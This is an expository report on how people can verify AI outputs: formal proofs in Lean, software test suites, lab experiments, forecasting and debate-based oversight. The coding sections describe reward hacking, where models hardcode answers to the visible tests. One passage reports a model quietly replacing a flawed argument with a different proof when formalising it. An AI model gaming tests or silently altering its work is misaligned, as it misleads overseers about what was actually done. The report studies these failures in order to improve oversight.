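Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a faulty formal version of the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered statement required, in effect, two primes whose sum minus the even number is 0. In ordinary arithmetic this is equivalent, but Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the altered statement for every even number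 from 6 upwards. All six kernels that Karazoupis tried correctly accepted the proof, since the altered statement is true.

The same practice of giving every function a value everywhere creates other traps. In Lean, dividing by 0 gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative number. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) saw an AI model write 12^(1/7), which Lean evaluated as 1 because it treated 1/7 as whole-number division and rounded it down to 0. They also warn that extra conditions can weaken a theorem. If the original theorem covers all numbers from 0 upwards but its Lean version covers only those from 1 upwards, the Lean version may be much easier to prove.

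People make subtler mistakes too. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, recall one from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a very careful project. The proof bounds how densely spheres can fill a large ball, with an error term that shrinks as the ball grows. The intended claim was that a single constant controls this error for all packings, but the proof shows only that for every packing there is such a constant. The two statements differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is".

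### How much people have to read

An overseer can find such mistakes without reading the whole proof, because a theorem's meaning depends only on its statement and the definitions the statement uses. A strange intermediate result can't make the final theorem false if the kernel has accepted everything. The Carleson project, for example, put its main statements and the definitions behind them into one file of 170 lines, less than 1% of the total.

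Kallel and El Louadi measured the Lean code for the ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups, is 223 lines long, which they think the right reader could get through in an afternoon.

Finding someone to check the statements may be hard. They introduce 218 definitions of their own instead of using Mathlib's, and someone has to compare each with the standard meaning. For the Connes result, this takes a specialist in a narrow field who also reads Lean and is willing to spend days on another organisation's claim. OpenAI lists the project as "agent-reviewed" in its records, meaning that AI agents reviewed it.

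The Connes result led to a public dispute when a critic wrote that the groups in OpenAI's construction don't meet one of the conjecture's conditions. Kallel and El Louadi cite this as something the Lean proof couldn't settle, but they also report that the Lean statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has checked that the groups meet the condition, and the criticism can't be right about the Lean version. A reader still needs to check the other definitions. Sienicki and Sienicki report further evidence against the conjecture, a different counterexample that another mathematician has since found with some AI assistance.

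Some statements are too long to check in an afternoon. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. There are so many largely because each of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups needs a description, and Mathlib lacks most of them. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, which nobody has proved, relies on more than 10,000 lines.

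Buzzard thinks the best evidence for the classification statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If a wrong definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that accidentally let extra groups onto the list, since that would make the theorem weaker but still provable.

Sometimes the code doesn't contain a statement of the result it accompanies, as with about 38 of the 290 October results that OpenAI released with Lean code. One of those papers proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the conjecture itself.

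### Errors in careful translations

A project at Imperial College gives the best idea of how often people get statements wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the statements of the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand, without the proofs. The papers came from one of the leading journals in mathematics, and the translators had experience with Lean. They reviewed each translation in depth, looking for missing conditions and odd special cases.

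They then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, audit every file. For 32 papers, the models found nothing of mathematical importance. For 11, they found translation mistakes that the people had missed. For the other 7, they found that the paper itself had left out a necessary assumption, so the theorem as printed was false.

Almost all the missing assumptions were trivial. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound that includes the logarithm of a certain size. If the size is 1, the logarithm and the bound are both 0, but the quantity being bounded is always positive. The theorem therefore needs the size to be at least 2. Any specialist would take that for granted, but Lean's users have to state such assumptions explicitly.

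The mistakes in 11 of 50 translations are more worrying because these were mostly the easier cases. The team had rated 207 papers by how hard their statements would be to translate. It translated 36 of the 40 easiest and none of the 74 in the two hardest groups, usually because Mathlib lacks the definitions. Error rates for the harder papers could well be higher. In a larger collection of 3,604 statements, many of them open conjectures, there have been 511 corrections for mistranslation, about one for every seven statements.

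By October, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 Annals statements in Lean. That gives some further reassurance, since none of those 40 can be false by accident.

### The written proof beside the Lean proof

Companies often publish a Lean proof together with a paper in ordinary mathematical language. Lean checks only the Lean proof, and the proof in the paper may be different.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a wrong proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. Instead of translating this argument, the model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

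We should expect this if a model's only target is a proof that Lean accepts. When a step in the paper is wrong or awkward to formalise, the model can replace it with another, and the kernel cannot detect the change.

They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation whose solution, φ, depends on a given function F of two variables. To bound the size of φ and its first m derivatives, the lemma needs the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5.

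The difference comes from how quickly the terms of a sum shrink. The proof breaks F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has size at most about |k|^−(m+4). Solving the equation can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m, which leaves |k|^−3. In two dimensions, the sum over all k is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so −3 is enough. The Lean proof uses −4, which requires one more derivative.

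The paper's bound looks right, and the Lean version is just more conservative. The extra derivative doesn't weaken the final theorem, because the functions in this part of the proof are smooth, that is, they have derivatives of every order. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch, in a bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean code uses a substantially different argument and reaches a different bound.

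Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Someone who only wants to know whether a smooth flow can blow up under a smooth force can ignore the matter. It is important to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in new work, since Lean has checked a weaker one, and to anyone trying to learn the method from the paper. They recommend that such papers go through the same peer review as any other, which seems right.

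### Sharing the reading with AI

When a theorem has a complete Lean proof, people have to read the final statement, every definition it uses that isn't already in a trusted library, and the list of axioms. They also have to read the written proof if they want to rely on it. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote the Lean code for a theorem from quantum computing theory, while the human team and an author of the original paper reviewed the main theorem and all its definitions, down to Lean's most basic terms.

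Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over this reading, even in principle. To check by computer that a formal statement matches an informal one, you would first need a formal version of the informal one, and a person would have to judge whether that version was faithful. This shows that faithfulness cannot be formally proved. But an AI model can read the paper and the code and judge faithfulness as a person does, so the practical question is how often it is wrong.

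The Annals audit is encouraging, since the models found mistakes experienced people had missed. Other results are mixed. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test of whether models could tell which of a paper's results its Lean code proves. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that the code fully covered a result, it was wrong 17.9% of the time, because the Lean version was weaker than the paper's. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the results that the code did cover. If GPT-6 Sol's record held up, an overseer could accept whatever it passed and have people read the rest, which would spare them about half the work on results the code does cover.

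Auditors also raise false alarms. In their review of OpenAI's August results, Sienicki and Sienicki describe an apparent error in a proof about quantum games. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped the bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but didn't apply to the one in the paper.

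An overseer can check some of an AI auditor's findings directly. Browning and colleagues told their models to try special cases and to look for a simple proof or disproof of each statement. If a model finds a three-line proof of a theorem that took a human expert eighty pages to prove, the translation is probably wrong, and Lean can confirm that the short proof works. Similarly, anyone can try the altered Goldbach statement on the number 20 and see that 3 + 3 isn't 20. If a model finds no mistakes, that is much weaker evidence, because there may be some it didn't look for.

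Sometimes neither a person nor a model can tell from a paper exactly what its authors meant. A term such as "Fourier transform" or "solution" can have several precise meanings, and specialists often expect readers to know which one applies. When the Imperial team couldn't tell, they wrote to the authors, and twelve answered questions about their work.

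## Tests, experiments and real outcomes as checks

When several current checkers accept a Lean proof, an overseer can safely treat the formal statement as true. Few other checks are as reliable. A faulty program can pass all its tests, and a useless drug can look promising in a dish of cells. The overseer has to judge how strong the evidence from such checks is.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

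Let p be the share of claims that were true before anyone checked them, s the chance that a true claim passes, and f the false-accept rate. A share ps of all the claims is true and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is false and passes. The share of accepted claims that are true is therefore

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 drug ideas with s = 0.8 and f = 0.05, which are common targets when biologists plan an experiment. If 100 of the ideas are right (p = 0.10), 80 of them pass, along with 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted ideas are right. If only 10 are right (p = 0.01), 8 of them pass equally careful experiments, along with about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, and the share drops to about 14%.

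A lower false-accept rate makes the quality of the ideas matter much less. This table keeps s at 0.8:

| Share true beforehand | f = 0.05 | f = 0.001 | f = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 44% | 99.9% |

A mathematician with a proof checker is roughly in the right-hand column, and can let a model try thousands of bad ideas and keep the one that passes. Biologists are usually in the left-hand column. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) similarly contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where a test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

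If an AI model produces ten times as many ideas of the same quality, a laboratory that tests them all gets ten times as many discoveries and false alarms, in the same proportion. But people who can test only a few ideas tend to pick their best ones, so the extra ideas may well be worse. If they are, a larger share of the ideas that pass will be false.

Repeating the test makes an idea that passes much more likely to be right. If p is 0.01, 14% of the ideas that pass once are right, 72% of those that pass twice, and 98% of those that pass three times, but only about half of the right ideas pass all three times. As with proof checkers, the calculation holds only if the tests make unrelated mistakes.

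### What a test suite covers

A test suite is a list of inputs, each with the output that a correct program should give. For example, the suite for a program that returns the number of days in a month might cover January, April and February 2023. A program that ignores leap years will pass, and so will one that contains only the three expected answers, 31, 30 and 28. The first is a mistake and the second is reward hacking, but their test results are identical. Adding February 2024 to the suite would catch both.

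Programmers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. A program that ignores leap years could still have 100% coverage, because coverage doesn't count the missing lines that would handle them.

When developers use tests as a training reward, the model learns to write whatever passes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts a solution as reward hacking if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that satisfy them. It then measures what share of the solutions that pass the visible tests are reward hacks. Including failed solutions would give a model too weak to pass any test a rate of zero, making it look honest.

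Developers can catch many of these tricks with hidden tests, which the model never sees. In *SpecBench* (2026), strong and weak models all scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. On the hidden tests, the weaker models did much worse, and even the strongest scored somewhat lower. *SpecBench* calls the difference between visible and hidden scores a reward hacking gap, but *Countdown-Code* warns that failing hidden tests isn't proof of reward hacking. The leap-year program would fail them too. For an overseer deciding whether to use the program, why it failed matters less than the fact that it failed.

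Somebody has to read the code to tell the two apart. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 700 solutions written by a model that had learned from tests. Sixty of them, or 8.6%, contained a trick, usually memorised answers to the sample cases. But 59 of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general method, so the tricks barely affected the benchmark score. They could still matter in training, where the reward was the share of tests passed, so a program might earn partial credit. About 5% of the expected outputs in the training tests were also wrong.

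More recent models seem to do this less, though the evidence is uneven. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it examined. It was far more common on ambiguous problems, where a model has little besides the tests to show what people want, but the study included only nine of these. The rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reported that the behaviour users had complained about in earlier Claude models was gone from recent ones. But at least one of the eight other models it studied attempted reward hacking on 18 of the 20 tasks, and more models tended to attempt it on harder tasks. The count also depends on judgement. On one task, every model showed a suspicious pattern that, on reflection, looked more like ordinary engineering.

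Hidden tests work best when someone other than whoever wrote the code writes them from the task description. They become less useful if developers keep using the scores to choose between versions of a model, because the tests gradually become another training target.

### More code than finished software

Users are another check on software, because they can ignore a program that doesn't do what they need. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

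Coding activity rose much more than the output that reached users. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, a 180% rise in coding activity came with 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, and estimate that AI is a poor substitute for the remaining human work. Reviewing and testing are presumably a large part of that work, but so are deciding what to build and persuading people to install it. Commits also vary in size, so 180% more commits may not mean 180% more useful code. The study therefore can't show how much of the shortfall comes from reviewing and testing.

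### Leukaemia drugs from Google's Co-Scientist

In laboratory science the check is an experiment, and people usually still carry it out. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament that gives each one a chess-style rating. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) found that the ratings rose the longer the system ran. But the system produces those ratings itself, so they are not an independent check. When experts ranked its answers to 11 research questions against those of three other models, it came out best, with an average rank of 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

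The laboratory tests are better evidence. The researchers asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its top 30 suggestions, and three of those slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. These three already had some evidence in their favour. For a harder test, the researchers asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against the disease. Experts again chose which to test, and one of the three tested, a compound called KIRA6, worked.

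The drug's effect depended on the cells. A concentration of 10 nanomolar halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells, while a control line of non-leukaemia cells needed 180, an 18-fold margin that Gottweis and colleagues call promising. A second leukaemia line needed 144. The other two needed 870 and 1,750, so a dose high enough to halve their growth would slow the control cells even more. Results were also mixed for the seven drug combinations the system proposed. In one cell line, five worked better than their separate ingredients would predict. Three did in another line, but only two did in both.

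Four of the eight single drugs succeeded, but we can't tell how much Co-Scientist contributed to that result. Many compounds harm cancer cells in a dish, and the oncologists had already removed most of the system's suggestions. A fair comparison would include drugs that oncologists picked without the system and drugs picked at random.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that we should ask which level of claim a test supports. Here the tests support claims about cells. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that they don't show that a drug helps patients, or that the software can do experiments by itself. Binimetinib, one of the first three drugs, halved the growth of some leukaemia cells at only 2 nanomolar, but it had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial in patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving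 it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which would need its own trial.

Two other tests gave stronger evidence that the system has good ideas. In one, experts chose three of its proposals for treating liver scarring, and drugs based on two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. In the other, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. A group had already found, but not yet published, that these pieces use tails from different viruses. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. It couldn't have copied the unpublished paper, although the people who set the question knew that it had an answer.

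### Robin and the size of an effect

Robin, a system by the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to choose the next experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Given the name of the disease, Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested five of these drugs. One worked, and a paper found in Robin's literature search had already shown that it could. People then tested ten more drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use for glaucoma.

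Robin's analysis in the preprint found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of debris 7.5-fold. A human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Without the human analysis, the preprint's larger figure would have looked much more impressive. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a later account, gives 1.89-fold for Robin and the same 1.75-fold for the human, so the two figures there agree fairly well.

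Such differences can arise because a machine measures thousands of individual particles, and an analyst has to decide which are living cells and which are dead cells or debris. Robin can run its analysis ten times and look for a consensus but, as with human raters, this evens out random mistakes but not shared ones.

The experiment also used fluorescent beads as a stand-in for the pieces of light-sensing cells that the tested cells normally clear away. Robin had suggested using the pieces themselves, but the researchers used beads because they had them available.

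Robin and Co-Scientist both appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. By then the Robin team had added tests on human eye cells grown from stem cells and a second drug, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm (Ghareeb 2026, *Robin*). These tests extend the first result, but the same team ran them, so they aren't an independent replication. The treatments still need preclinical and clinical testing, according to Nature Asia.

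### The A-Lab dispute

A few years earlier, chemists argued over how to interpret results from the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where robots mix powders, heat them and measure the result. The lab identifies what it has made by X-ray diffraction. Atoms scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how they are arranged, so each material produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

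In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's diffraction patterns and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. A common problem was disorder. A crystal might be predicted to hold two metals arranged like the squares of a chessboard, one on the white squares and the other on the black. In the real powder, the metals may be scattered over the squares at random, and chemists may already know that disordered material. The ordered and disordered versions can have patterns that differ by only a few weak peaks, which an automatic analysis easily misses.

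Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better but defended the demonstration of what a robotic laboratory could do. The disagreement was over what the powders were, not whether the robots had made and measured them. Repeating the experiments wouldn't have helped, because the same software would have made the same mistake each time.

DeepMind had a related problem with the 2.2 million crystal structures it announced that year. Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* reports that materials scientists who analysed the compounds found them "mostly junk".

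### Kosmos and the use of old data

Some systems generate and test hypotheses using only existing data, so they need no laboratory. Kosmos, from the FutureHouse offshoot Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run.

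Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of Kosmos's reports without seeing its code or sources, and confirmed 79.4%. They could reproduce 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. The last figure is rough because it represents 11 statements out of 19. Still, Kosmos gets interpretations wrong most often, and they are usually what a reader wants from a scientific report.

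Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced about radiation and cancer, comparing each with random alternatives. One hypothesis was that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. Data existed for only four cell lines, and three quarters of randomly chosen sets of five genes predicted the response at least as well, so they rejected the hypothesis. They called a second hypothesis, that a set of 12 genes predicts the return of prostate cancer, plausible but uncertain.

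The one clear success in Nusrat and Nusrat's audit was a gene called CDO1, whose activity predicted part of the response to radiation in breast cancer cells. Only 0.39% of 10,000 random genes did as well. That is strong evidence if Kosmos chose CDO1 for other reasons and then tested it. But 0.39% is 39 genes, so a system that searched all 10,000 for the best predictor would be sure to find one about as good. The audit can't show which of these happened because it reused the data that Kosmos had analysed, as Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge.

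Fresh data would provide a stronger check. In one of five case studies in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), the open-source system OpenScientist built a model that predicts survival from proteins in the blood. The model also worked on a group of patients whose data had been held back. Like a hidden test for software, this works because the system can't tailor its answer to data it hasn't seen.

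Anthropic has again combined agents with a laboratory. In September 2026 it announced the first discovery from its new biology lab. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes the discovery as an unusual pattern of DNA in the genetic code of viruses. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a magazine report, says that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern around an enzyme that biologists already knew. Critics objected that finding an odd pattern is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what the pattern does.

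The finding may not have been new either. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a biologist at the University of Copenhagen said his team had already found the pattern and had been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic denies that it learned from his conversations. An experiment can show what the enzyme does but not who found the pattern first.

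### A backlog of untested ideas

Some laboratories are accumulating ideas faster than they can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

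Checking also takes some of the time that AI saves. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its outputs. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

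A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad, because a laboratory with more ideas than it can test can choose the best. But in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year, again with s = 0.8 and f = 0.05. By the formula, if one in ten of the ideas it tests is right, it can expect eight true findings and four or five false ones. If one in a hundred is right, it can expect about one true finding and five false ones. Picking better ideas could therefore add as many true findings as a tenfold increase in laboratory space. Codreanu hopes that AI will help pick them, but its rankings are opinions, and the laboratory will learn how good they are only if it also tests some of the ideas that the AI ranked low.

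### Storms and forecasting contests

An overseer can check some claims just by waiting. If a model forecasts that a hurricane will reach a certain point on Friday, the overseer can compare the forecast with the storm's position that day, which weather services measure anyway. The model can't have memorised the answer, because nobody has it yet, and the forecast can't affect the storm's path.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has done well on this check. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (September 2026) compared it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted the storms' paths better, by up to 30% at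 five days, and their strength about as well. Forecasters can trust such a record without understanding how the model works, although a season has a limited number of storms, and the model could still be wrong about a very unusual one.

Forecasts about politics or the economy usually come as probabilities, which one outcome can't prove wrong. Even if a forecaster is right to give events a 70% chance, three in ten of them won't happen. Contest organisers therefore score many forecasts together, using a rule that rewards forecasters for giving the probability they actually believe. One such rule subtracts 1 from the probability if the event happened, or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, while one who says 100% will average 0.30, even though exaggerated confidence often impresses human raters.

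The forecasting site Metaculus uses a different formula with the same property. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so the latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, and either team could be somewhat better. The bots' improvement since 2025 is much larger than that margin. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by about 12 points.

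Individual results also suggest that the best bots are about as good as the best human forecasters. In Wilson's comparison, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. In August a bot was leading it and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company. AI systems finished first and second, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

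This record covers questions that resolve within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how far it carries over to other kinds of questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a certain party won an election. If the party loses, the forecast can't be scored. Governments and companies mostly need conditional forecasts like this, because they want to know what each of their options would lead to.

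### A trial with 106,000 women

Waiting for the outcome also fails when people act on the prediction. If an AI system flags a mammogram and doctors remove a tumour, nobody will find out what would have happened without the warning. A randomised trial gets around this by using the system for some patients and not others, then comparing the two groups.

Researchers in Sweden began such a trial of breast cancer screening in April 2021 and enrolled about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. For the other half, radiologists worked with an AI system. In the full results, radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026). In the interim results, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer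 (January 2026).

Finding more cancers isn't enough to show that screening has improved, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also spent another two years counting the cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which the screening had missed. They found 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 12%.

Two counts of this size will often differ by about 13 by chance, so the trial can't show that AI reduced these cancers. It does give good evidence that AI didn't increase them much, which was the trial's main question. The researchers would have needed more than half a million women to confirm a 12% reduction. Finding out whether AI-supported screening saves lives would take even more women and many more years. A hospital that buys such a system today will presumably get a newer version that the trial didn't test.

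## Judging with the help of AI: critique, decomposition and debate

No proof checker can verify a policy memo or a research plan, and its results may come too late to inform the decision to follow it, so somebody has to read it and judge it. If that person is less expert than the model that wrote it, other AI models can help by pointing out mistakes, doing part of the checking or arguing the opposite case. But these models can also be wrong or learn to mislead.

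### Critique

In the simplest method, one model answers a question, another model (or a second copy of the first) lists possible flaws in the answer, and a person reads both and judges the answer. The person only has to decide whether each flaw is real, rather than find the flaws unaided.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help human raters find flaws in answers. Raters who saw the critiques found more flaws of every severity, though the biggest increase was in minor ones. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. They also rated the answers lower, but that doesn't show that their ratings were more accurate, because a critic can make a good answer look bad by inventing problems.

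### Splitting a question into parts

Suppose someone has to decide whether a hundred-page design for a dam has a serious flaw. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method called iterated amplification for such cases:

1. The person splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the spillway could cope with the worst flood on record.
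2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that combined answer directly.
5. The improved model answers the smaller questions in the next cycle.

At first the model's answers are useless, so it learns only what the person can work out alone. It can then help the person with slightly harder questions, and so on. If all goes well, the final model does roughly what an enormous team of copies of that person would do.

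The researchers tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a short program split up the problems, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can split up real questions, as the paper acknowledges.

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to rating. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose that developers train one AI agent on ordinary human ratings, then use it to help people rate the work of the next, more capable agent. They assume that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. They give yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question, and suggest asking for an explanation as well. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes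 that each level relies on feedback from the one below, so a mistake near the bottom could affect everything above it.

Small questions aren't always easy to judge out of context. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even if each judge is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will judge every step of a 20-step argument correctly only 36% of the time.

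### Debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models compete to convince a human judge:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge couldn't have listed all these considerations but can follow each one as it comes up. Alice isn't allowed to switch to Hawaii, so the debate stays on a single line of argument.

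The debate proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth, and developers can use the models' answers after training without holding a debate each time.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right half the time. Someone who asks a chatbot to defend its answer is in a similar position to the judge, except that the chatbot chose the answer itself.

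### A debate about a long computation

A debate can settle a dispute about a computation far too long for the judge to repeat. The following example is a small version of one by Irving and colleagues.

A program counts the primes from 0 to 1,023 by testing each number. The right total is 172, but Alice says it is 173. The judge can add and test a single number, but has no time to test all 1,024. In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in half and says how many primes are in each half. The judge checks that her two numbers add up to her previous claim, and Bob says which half's count is wrong.

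| Round | Alice's claims | Half that Bob disputes | True count in that half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–511: 97; 512–1023: 76 | 512–1023 | 75 |
| 2 | 512–767: 38; 768–1023: 38 | 768–1023 | 37 |
| 3 | 768–895: 19; 896–1023: 19 | 896–1023 | 18 |
| 4 | 896–959: 8; 960–1023: 11 | 960–1023 | 10 |
| 5 | 960–991: 5; 992–1023: 6 | 992–1023 | 5 |
| 6 | 992–1007: 2; 1008–1023: 4 | 992–1007 | 1 |
| 7 | 992–999: 1; 1000–1007: 1 | 1000–1007 | 0 |
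| 8 | 1000–1003: 1; 1004–1007: 0 | 1000–1003 | 0 |
| 9 | 1000–1001: 0; 1002–1003: 1 | 1002–1003 | 0 |
| 10 | 1002: 0; 1003: 1 | 1003 | 0 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 1,003 is prime. The judge tests 1,003, finds that it is 17 × 59, and rules for Bob. The judge has done ten additions and tested one number.

If Alice had truthfully said 172, she could have given the right count for every half, and Bob would have ended up disputing a correct number. Since each round halves the range, a computation with a billion steps needs only 30 rounds. The method also works for a simulation without randomness, with Alice giving its state at the halfway point.

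### What debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can check only simple steps can settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems, if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. A weak verifier can also settle these questions by questioning a single prover. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy because no real model could solve every problem in PSPACE.

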